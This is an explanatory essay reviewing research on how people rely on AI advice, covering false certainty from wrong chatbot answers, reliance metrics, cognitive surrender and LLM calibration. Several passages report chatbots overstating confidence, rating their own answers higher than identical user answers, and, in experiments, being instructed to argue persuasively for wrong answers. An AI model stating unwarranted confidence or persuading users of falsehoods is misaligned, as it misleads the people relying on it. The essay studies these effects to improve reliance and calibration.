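Only Study 2 measured withholding and confidence together. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that withholding fell from 44% to 3% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%, but the withholding figures come from Study 1b and the confidence figures from Study 2, where withholding started at 17%. In the table, wrong answers are the total minus the right and withheld answers.

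| Study 2 | No stakes, without AI | No stakes, with AI | Stakes, without AI | Stakes, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 27.6% | 10.0% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Withheld | 17.3% | 1.4% | 21.1% | 1.8% |
| Wrong | 55.1% | 88.6% | 45.5% | 80.9% |
| Mean confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Without stakes, unaided participants were about as confident as they were accurate, while those with AI had an overconfidence gap of 66 points. With AI, confidence was 46 points higher and accuracy 18 points lower, for a total of 64 points of false certainty. The second law-school study found no false certainty, but GPT-4o was right much more often in that study than its users would have been alone. Whether AI causes false certainty evidently depends heavily on how good its answers are.

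AI raised the share of wrong answers by 33.5 percentage points. Of that rise, 15.9 points came from people withholding judgment less often and 17.6 from fewer right answers, so AI also led people to get questions wrong that they would have got right by themselves. Many seem to have copied the advice. Two of the 18 stored replies contained an answer the researchers accepted as right, so someone who copied every reply would have scored about 11%, close to the participants' 10%.

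The scoring may explain part of the drop in correct answers. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) point out that people can also handle uncertainty by giving a less precise answer. Monica drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, but Marcoccia and colleagues accepted "a car" as correct, so an unaided participant could get the point with a vague answer. The advice named a particular Fiat or Alfa Romeo, so anyone who copied it was wrong.

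With stakes of plus or minus ten cents, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The average earnings per question were

without AI: 0.334 × $0.10 − 0.455 × $0.10 = −$0.012

with AI: 0.173 × $0.10 − 0.809 × $0.10 = −$0.064

Over six questions, that is a loss of about 7 cents without AI and 38 cents with it. A participant who declined every question would have lost nothing, so both groups answered too often.

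Judged by their own confidence ratings, people with AI were right to answer, and their mistake was to believe the advice. If they had been correct 73.5% of the time, as their average rating implies, each answer would have earned them nearly 5 cents on average. The unaided participants' choice to answer is harder to justify. Even if they rated every withheld question at zero, their average confidence in the answers they gave was at most 48%, which is below the break-even point. This treats the ratings as probabilities, and some people may have enjoyed guessing more than saving a few cents.

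### A lower threshold or more confidence?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The threshold may instead stay the same, with false confidence making people think they have met it. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, which includes an interview with Capraro, says that the paper did not establish why people answered more often and had not yet been peer reviewed.

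Koriat and Goldsmith's model allows for both explanations and a simpler one. AI may give people an answer when they had none, make them think an answer is more likely to be right, or lower the confidence they require before giving it (their cut-off). Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions are a precedent for the second effect, since they misled students without changing their cut-offs much. The students still skipped roughly two-thirds of these questions, but their average confidence was only 32%. If it had been 74%, as it was among participants with AI and stakes, they would have given most of their answers even with the same cut-off.

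By a rough calculation, higher confidence alone could explain nearly all of the drop in withheld answers between the groups with stakes. In Study 2, participants' average confidence ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points within each condition. The calculation assumes that confidence follows a bell curve with this spread and that people withhold answers when their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. In the group with stakes but no AI, mean confidence was 37.7 and people withheld 21% of answers, which implies a threshold of about 16. With the same threshold and the AI group's mean of 73.5, people would withhold 1.7% of answers, close to the actual 1.8%. For the groups without stakes, the same method predicts 0.4%, compared with an actual 1.4%.

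The close match in the first case is partly luck. The 27 points describe differences between people, not between one person's answers, and ratings that stop at 0 and 100 cannot follow a bell curve exactly. The meaning of the ratings is also unclear when people withheld. Someone who typed "I don't know" and is then asked how confident she is in her answer could reasonably say either 0 or 100. But the calculation shows that the fall in withholding can be explained without a lower threshold, so the fall alone is not evidence for one.

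Researchers could separate the explanations by running Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure with and without AI. Everyone would give a best answer to every question, rate their confidence in it, and then choose which answers to submit for money. If AI lowers the threshold for answering, people with AI will submit a larger share of the answers they rate at 40% than people without AI do. If it only raises confidence, both groups will submit the same share at each level of confidence, but people with AI will have fewer answers at 40%. The advice would need to vary in how convincing it was, or there would be too few low ratings to compare. *No Special K!* (2007), a study of penalties for errors on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, offers another method, signal detection theory, which separates a person's readiness to answer from their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

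The two explanations call for different remedies. If false confidence is the problem, people should start saying "I don't know" again once they are shown how unreliable the advice is. If their threshold for answering has dropped, they may keep answering even after they learn to doubt the AI.

### Would a better adviser have the same effect?

All five experiments used the same six film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the effect in any field where AI readily gives a confident answer. But people can't work out a film detail such as the color of a turtle by reasoning, whereas an accountant who reads a doubtful claim about her contract can check it against the contract. The experiments also didn't test wrong answers from a person or a printed sheet, so any ready-made answer might have reduced withholding as much as the AI's did.

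Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with the older finding that people give advice too little weight. The comparison is loose, because they did not ask participants for a first answer before showing the advice. Someone who had never seen *Momo* may have had no opinion to weigh against it. The stakes were also small. With a reward of ten cents for each correct answer and a penalty of a dollar for each mistake, answering would break even at 91% confidence, which is above the average confidence of people with AI. People whose threshold still responded normally to payoffs should then withhold judgment often.

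The largest gap is that no group received mostly reliable advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants could not have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was wrong. But participants had no easy way of knowing that, and their trust may have been reasonable given what they knew of other chatbots. In July 2026 the researchers put the same six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three answered the question about Monica's vehicle incorrectly, but 13 of the 18 replies (72%) matched the study's accepted answers. That rate is close to the confidence participants had in answers they had mostly taken from a much worse model.

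With an adviser that is right 72% of the time, copying every answer would earn an average of 4.4 cents per question at the same stakes, and declining would earn nothing. A person who stopped saying "I don't know" would be making the better choice on average. She would earn more if she could recognize the 28% of answers that are wrong and decline those questions. An experiment with mixed advice would show whether people keep any ability to recognize wrong answers.

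## Following AI advice: when reliance is appropriate

On the film questions, someone who copied every answer from an adviser that was right 72% of the time would have made money despite copying its mistakes. More generally, if an adviser is right more often than you are, and you can't tell its wrong answers from its right ones, your best policy is to follow it every time. Replacing its answer with your own is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

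Suppose the accountant takes a longer quiz on employment law, with 100 questions that each have two possible answers. She and the AI get the same 50 questions right, and both get another 10 wrong. Of the remaining 40, the AI is right on 30 and she is right on 10. Alone, she would score 60 and the AI would score 80.

The AI is right on 30 of their 40 disagreements, so she scores 80 if she follows it every time. If she matches that rate by following it on a random three-quarters of the disagreements and trusting herself on the rest, she gets 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25 of the 40 right and scores 75.

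Questions that the user and the AI both get right add equally to both scores, so whichever has the higher score must be right more often when they disagree. The argument therefore doesn't need a separate assumption about disagreements.

The case for following AI advice assumes that the AI is right more often than the user, and this has to hold for the kind of question at hand. An AI could score 80% on a whole quiz and still do worse than an accountant on the questions about accounting. For some questions, it is not clear what being right would mean. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. A chatbot may know more than the accountant about pensions and train times, but there is no answer key for how much an extra hour at home is worth to her.

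The second premise, that she can't recognise the adviser's errors, is rarely completely true, because most people catch some. But overriding the adviser helps only if they catch enough errors to make up for the right answers they reject.

The argument also covers only two options, her own answer and the AI's. In practice she can read the contract, ask a lawyer or decline to answer, and any of these may be worth the trouble when a mistake would be serious. The argument also depends on all mistakes being equally bad, but an adviser that is usually right may be a poor one to follow if its few mistakes are ruinous. Finally, the argument is only about which answer she should act on. It does not require what philosophers call preemption, where an expert's judgment replaces a person's own reasons, so she could keep thinking about the questions while submitting the AI's answers.

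### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of them only compared people's final answers with the advice. This method can't distinguish someone who adopted the AI's answer from someone who had already reached the same answer.

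Another ten used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which require the judge-advisor design. The measures count only cases in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

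Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Researchers need both measures because the same change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose advice came with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw which features the AI had used, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The examples may have made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not help people reject bad advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

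To score 1 on both measures, the accountant would have to know who was right in every disagreement. That is too much to ask, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that she used the advice badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with the best that anyone could do with the information available. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then calculate two scores:

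- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

A person over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower. Guo and colleagues divide the gap between her score and the benchmark into two parts:

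reliance loss = (benchmark − best possible score at her reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best possible score at her reliance level − her actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

A person has a reliance loss if she follows the AI too often or too rarely, and a discrimination loss if she follows it on the wrong questions.

Suppose that 12 of the accountant's 40 disagreements with the AI are about accountants' contracts, and she is right on 8 of those. The AI is right on 26 of the other 28. An ideal decision-maker would trust her on the 12 and the AI on the 28, and would score 50 + 8 + 26 = 84. The benchmark is therefore 84, compared with a baseline of 80.

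| What she does when they disagree | Reliance level | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0% | 0 | 1 | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 1 | 0 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the AI on 28 questions chosen at random | 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 74 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Follows the AI except on accountants' contracts | 70% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 84 | 0 | 0 |

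In the third row, the accountant follows the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but scores six points less than if she had always followed it. Always following the AI counts as over-reliance by this definition and gives a relative self-reliance of zero, but it is still her best policy unless she notices that the AI is weak on accountants' contracts.

The third row also helps to explain a puzzle that Guo and colleagues describe. Many experiments have found that people with AI advice do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of these people's mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. In the third row the accountant gets 26 questions wrong. She rejected right advice on 9 of these, gave up a right answer for wrong advice on 7, and made the same mistake as the AI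 on 10. She would do better to follow the AI every time, even though a count of final answers shows 17 cases of overreliance and 9 of underreliance, which makes it seem that she should follow it less.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it. They scored lower than the AI would have alone, whatever explanation they saw, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Together, the people and the AI did better than either alone, but still scored well below the benchmark. Participants followed the AI slightly too often, but nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

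The benchmark in these comparisons is probably too high. Almost every question in the data was unique, so the main calculation effectively lets the ideal decision-maker know which answer was right. This exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with coarser information and came to the same conclusions.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) examined cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three preregistered studies had 1,372 participants, including those in a small online replication of the first study. The researchers do not consider surrender irrational in itself, and note that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice.

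Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is ten. Participants with AI access had GPT-4o beside each question and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, chosen at random, always with a short explanation.

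In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the AI. Those working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access got 71.0% right when the AI was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. These two figures include the nearly half of questions on which people did not consult the AI. When they did consult it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8%.

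If the AI is right on a share *q* of questions, and people's behavior stays the same, simple arithmetic gives their average accuracy:

accuracy with access = 71.0% × *q* + 31.5% × (1 − *q*)

This is higher than 45.8% when *q* is above about 36%, so access to the AI would help on average even if the AI were somewhat less accurate than its users. If people copied a fixed share of its answers, right or wrong, access would help only when the AI was more accurate than they were. Users must therefore have recognised some of its errors, or consulted it mainly on questions they would have got wrong anyway. On balance, right advice corrected 46% of the answers that people would otherwise have got wrong, while wrong advice spoiled 31% of those they would have got right.

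But the same figures support deference to a good adviser. When people consulted the AI, they overrode right advice 7.3% of the time and wrong advice 20.2% of the time. Overriding helps on balance only if it corrects more answers than it spoils:

20.2% × (1 − *q*) > 7.3% × *q*

This holds only when *q* is below about 73%. If the AI were more accurate than that, participants who consulted it would have done better by never overriding it. The true cut-off is probably a little lower, because people who override wrong advice don't always find the right answer.

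People with access to AI advice rated their overall confidence at 77.0, which was 11.7 points higher than the 65.3 reported by those working alone. Their accuracy averaged about 51% because about half of the advice was wrong, but this was still 5.5 points higher than without access. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from 19.5 to 25.8 points, so only about half of the extra confidence was false certainty.

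Confidence did not fall significantly when people happened to get more wrong advice. If confidence stayed at 77 regardless of the AI's accuracy, false certainty would disappear once the AI was right about 66% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to that, at 68%, in the law-school comparison, which found no false certainty. However, the tasks were too different for this agreement to be much evidence.

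#### How much of it was surrender?

Across the three studies, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the first outcome as cognitive surrender and the second as cognitive offloading.

These counts don't measure how hard anyone thought. Someone counts as having surrendered even if they read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing, or had already thought of ten cents and asked the AI only to check. Participants gave no first answer, so the studies have the problem that Schemmer's measures were meant to solve. This matters because the AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided.

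In Study 1, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all questions, but people consulted the AI on only 52.8% of them. If wrong advice made no difference when people didn't consult the AI, and those who did were otherwise typical, a rough calculation suggests that in about 27% of the cases where they consulted it, wrong advice made them miss a question they would have got right. They followed wrong advice in about 80% of those cases, so most of the times they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

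As with the film questions, participants' trust in the AI was not obviously unreasonable. Nobody had told them that it would be wrong half the time, and it was still slightly more accurate than people working alone.

#### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave half of the participants only 30 seconds for each question. The time limit lowered accuracy without AI, measured with one question per person, from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the AI at least twice, accuracy with right advice was 80.0% without the limit and 71.3% with it. With wrong advice, it was 20.4% and 12.1%. To match accuracy without AI, the advice this group received had to be right about 44% of the time without the limit and about 35% with it. These people had chosen to use the AI often and may have differed from the rest, but the direction makes sense, because a less accurate adviser can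 still improve on the answers people work out in less time.

Study 3 tested whether people would rely on the AI more selectively if they had a reason to be careful. Some participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% vs. 87.6%), so they had not just become more suspicious of the AI. At the paid group's rates, overriding would help more often than it hurt if the AI was right less than about 84% of the time.

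| Study 3 | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy with access, right advice | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy with access, wrong advice | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy with access, all questions | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The table is less encouraging than the doubling of overrides. Reward and feedback raised accuracy without AI by nearly 22 points. But when the AI was wrong, people still lost over a quarter of the right answers they would have given unaided (28% without reward and feedback, 29% with them). Reward and feedback may have increased overrides mainly because people worked harder and more often had a right answer of their own. With reward and feedback, people also did about as well without the AI, which was wrong half the time, so its advice no longer helped them. Each person answered only one question without AI, so the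 figures in the first row are imprecise.

In Study 3, people also rated their confidence after each question. Their average confidence was 82.2 with access to the AI and 77.5 without it. Confidence did not differ significantly between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong, but higher confidence was still associated with better odds of being right.

Study 3 gave the same people both the reward and the feedback, so it can't show which one made the difference. Experiments by Jones and colleagues tested feedback separately.

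### Finding out how good the adviser is

People need some evidence that an adviser is usually right before they can follow it for that reason. Jones and colleagues tested whether people could get this evidence from their own conversations with an LLM. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the LLM. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time ("helpful") or the wrong answer every time ("unhelpful"). Some versions of the experiment also included a "mixed" assistant that was right half the time. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants relied on the assistant after the first four.

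In their third experiment, the researchers randomly chose which participants would learn the right answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was always about the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the LLM always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often it talked participants out of their right answer.

| | After a helpful assistant | After an unhelpful assistant |
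|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to rely on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. An earlier experiment without feedback had the same result on questions people felt unsure about. The LLM persuaded them 90% of the time after giving four right answers and 89% of the time after giving four wrong ones.

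Even with feedback, people kept giving the unhelpful assistant another chance. In the first experiment, it had been wrong in all of the first four conversations, and participants had just seen the right answers. It still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth, which again concerned a question they felt unsure about. Trust seems to start high and fall when people see mistakes, rather than start low and grow. It can fall only if people find out about the mistakes, which is hard when feedback comes late or never, as with career advice.

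The 67% figure also shows a limit to what people can learn from feedback. Those participants had good reason to rely on the assistant, which had been right four times out of four, but two-thirds of them abandoned a correct answer they had been very sure of when it gave wrong advice. Guo and colleagues distinguish between knowing how often an AI is right and knowing whether it is right in a particular case. Participants learned from feedback how often the assistant had been right, but this could not help them recognise its next mistake, and by raising their trust, it made them more likely to accept that mistake.

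People can sometimes recognise a mistake when they know enough about the question. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the LLM disagreed with a participant and the participant could not tell from its record whether it was right. They estimated that participants who began with the right answer gave it up 82% of the time if they were 50% confident and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference among participants who began with a wrong answer, who gave it up 83% and 77% of the time at the same confidence levels. So people who were sure of a right answer kept it more often than people who were equally sure of a wrong one. Those who were unsure were about as easy to mislead as to correct, as the case for deference assumes.

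#### Comparison with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant. The researchers told them only that they would talk to "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Everyone received feedback. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, before either kind of adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 50% of the time.

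A good record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 55% if it had been right in half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers may have gained less trust from being right because they often had to defend answers they did not understand. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

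Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time. Its smaller drop (15 points, compared with 32 for humans) suggests that a chatbot's errors are harder to recognise than a person's, but the difference between the drops was not statistically significant.

An ordinary chatbot, which isn't instructed to persuade anyone of a wrong answer, may back down when a user objects to a mistake. Even the LLMs in these experiments abandoned their assigned position in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for something false. The human advisers were other participants with no particular expertise, so the results don't show that people trust a chatbot more than a doctor or a lawyer.

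### When the advice gets better

As AI systems become more accurate, people who follow them blindly make fewer mistakes on average. Someone who copies every answer from an AI that is right 98% of the time will be wrong 2% of the time. Her own judgment can also add less, since catching every error would raise her accuracy by only two percentage points.

A user who tries to catch an accurate AI's mistakes could easily lower her own accuracy. In Study 3 of Shaw and Nave, participants with reward and feedback overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time and right advice 7.8% of the time. If they did the same with an AI that was right on 98 questions out of 100, they would on average reject between seven and eight right answers and catch less than one wrong one. They would score about 91, compared with 98 if they accepted every answer. In practice they would probably override the AI less often, at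 least if they knew how accurate it was.

The opposite worry is that people will stop noticing errors once they are rare. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give some support for this, since a good record made people easier to mislead. In the first experiment, when the LLM argued for a falsehood in the last conversation, it persuaded 96% of those who had seen it be right every time and 71% of those who had seen it be right half the time. These groups had only 24 and 21 people, and each person had seen only four earlier answers. A much longer experiment would be needed to show how people respond to the first mistake after hundreds of right answers.

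Whether people are worse off when they stop checking an improved AI depends on how good they were at catching its errors. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people who override it at the Study 3 rates are right 82% of the time. If it improves to 85% and they stop checking altogether, they will be right 85% of the time, so they are better off.

An expert has more to lose. Suppose an employment lawyer corrects 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects only 5% of its right answers. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, she is right on

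0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 92%

of questions. If the AI improves to 90% and she stops checking, she falls to 90%. Had she kept checking as well as before, she would have reached 93.5%. So a better AI can leave her clients with slightly worse advice if it makes her less careful.

We can learn little about people like her from most of the evidence. The participants were laypeople in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and nearly half of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Such people often have little knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's, so the case for deference is strongest for them.

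Averages also don't show how much the remaining mistakes matter. Suppose the AI makes two mistakes in a hundred answers. If both are misspelled street names, copying them does the accountant no harm. If one concerns the clause that would stop her working for a competitor, it may matter more than the other 99 answers together. Even without knowing which answers are wrong, she can see which ones would do serious harm if they were, so she can check those and follow the AI on the rest.

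## Communicating uncertainty: from the model's confidence to the user's

The accountant would have less to check if the chatbot marked its doubtful answers. An LLM computes something like a degree of doubt about each answer, but the chatbot conveys little of it to her. The doubt can be lost because four quantities can differ: how often the model is right on questions of that kind, the probability it computes for its answer, the confidence its words or numbers express, and how sure she is after reading them.

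Suppose a user asks whether she can start a new job on 1 March. The model is right on 60% of questions like this one, but it computes a probability of 70% for its answer. It writes "Yes, you can start on 1 March", and she ends up 95% sure. Her confidence is 35 points too high. Ten points come from the model's miscalibration, and the other 25 arise because the sentence contains no sign of doubt.

### The probabilities inside the model

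An LLM writes by computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". On an open question, they can let the model answer, ask it whether that answer is true, and read off the probability of the word "true". Chatbots don't normally show users these probabilities.

Researchers often use the expected calibration error to measure how well such figures are calibrated. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. If a model gets 40 of 50 answers right at 90% confidence and 30 of 50 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 10 points and 0, so the error is 5 points.

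*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On exam questions from 57 subjects, tuning and the chat format together raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but also raised average calibration error from 6 points to 22. Most of the increase in calibration error came from tuning and the rest from the chat format. The error rose from 6 points to 11 in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 6 to 42 in the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

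Poorly calibrated probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that the internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o distinguished the two fairly well, with areas under the curve of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. A chatbot built on these models could therefore have given users useful information about which answers to doubt.

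### The confidence a model states

A user can also ask a chatbot how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state the probability that their answers were right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right, an overconfidence gap of 9 points. This gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law-school test, where 58.6% of their answers were right, and all but the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

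The researchers also built a test whose difficulty they could vary without changing the task. They gave each model a person's sex and the age the person had already reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. They then asked for the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and calculated the real chance from US life tables. For the one-year range, the stated chance averaged 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the stated chance averaged 80.5%, while the real chance was 92.0%.

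People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence varies too little with difficulty. A model whose stated confidence is near 60% on every question will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The stated figure is then most inflated on the questions where users most need a warning.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on the life-expectancy test than ordinary chat models.

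| Life-expectancy test | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Correlation between stated confidence and real chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated figures that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

So the 9-point gap may overstate the problem for newer reasoning models. But this test makes calibration easier. The models may have seen the life tables in training, and the difficulty of each question is obvious, since anyone can see that getting a date right to within one year is harder than to within 20. A question about an employment contract has no such clue to its difficulty. Model size also seems to help. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident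 on open-ended questions.

The confidence a model states also depends on whose answer it is rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how likely a given answer to a question was to be right, presenting the answer sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale of phrases running from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

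The models were overconfident in both cases. Each question had four options, only one of them correct, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The total averaged 135% to 243% for answers attributed to the user and 198% to 315% for answers attributed to the model, depending on how confidence was measured. If the accountant asks "How sure are you?" straight after getting an answer, she will probably get an inflated figure. She may get a better one by asking in a new conversation, with the answer pasted in as if it were her own. The researchers recommend this method, which improved calibration, but they tested it only on questions with definite answers.

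### Why the wording sounds so sure

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score *R*, so that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(*R*(A) − *R*(B))

where σ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Developers then train the LLM to write answers that score highly. If people tend to pass over answers that begin "I'm not sure", hedged answers will score lower, and the LLM will learn to leave the hedge out even when doubt is justified.

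Steyvers et al. and Michael et al. mention this explanation only as a conjecture, but other researchers have tested parts of it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference data and found that people disliked hedging. In direct comparisons, they also chose plain statements slightly more often than ones with added expressions of certainty. Models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while the untuned versions did the opposite.

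Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models by attaching a high or a low confidence score to identical answers. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even when people had rejected the answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar fault in more recent reward models. They added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers, and all five reward models they tested scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the right answer carried the hedge, the reward models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

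A biased reward model doesn't prove that the LLM trained on it becomes overconfident, so Leng and colleagues also ran the training. In two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, standard RLHF generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration. They then changed the reward. One of their methods scores the answer without its stated confidence, compares that score with a running average, and adjusts it:

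new reward = score + 2 × (score − average score) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

An answer that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence. An answer 1 point below the average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence but gains 0.8 at 10%. The model therefore does best by stating high confidence only for its above-average answers. This method and a related one that retrains the reward model both reduced calibration error. On school mathematics problems, the retrained reward model cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

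This is experimental evidence that preference training can cause overconfidence, since changing only the reward changed the result. The evidence comes from small models that stated their confidence as a number. It is reasonable to infer that the same process explains the tone of the large commercial chatbots, but their developers may train them differently.

Preference training is also unlikely to be the whole cause. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small English, Japanese and Classical Chinese language models that had no preference training. None of them hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. How often they hedged seemed to depend on the writing style of their training texts. If larger models start out the same way, preference training removes hedges that already did not track the models' errors, and stopping it would not by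 itself produce useful ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which they did not test. Once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it, so the explanation may sound confident because the answer came first.

### What users take the words to mean

In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people saw questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. When the explanations were in the models' usual style, people's estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.59 to 0.60 for these estimates and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities, so most of the information in those probabilities did not reach people.

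Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions so that the models' internal confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who trusted the models about the right amount on ordinary questions would have trusted them too much on these. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

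In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that varied in wording and length. The models wrote that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of the answer, and participants' confidence rose and fell accordingly. Participants were also more confident in long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty, about nine words in all. The extra text did not help them recognise errors. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word replies. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and an expert might have found mistakes in the longer text. A layperson who gets six paragraphs about a job offer, as the accountant did, may be more confident partly because of the reply's length.

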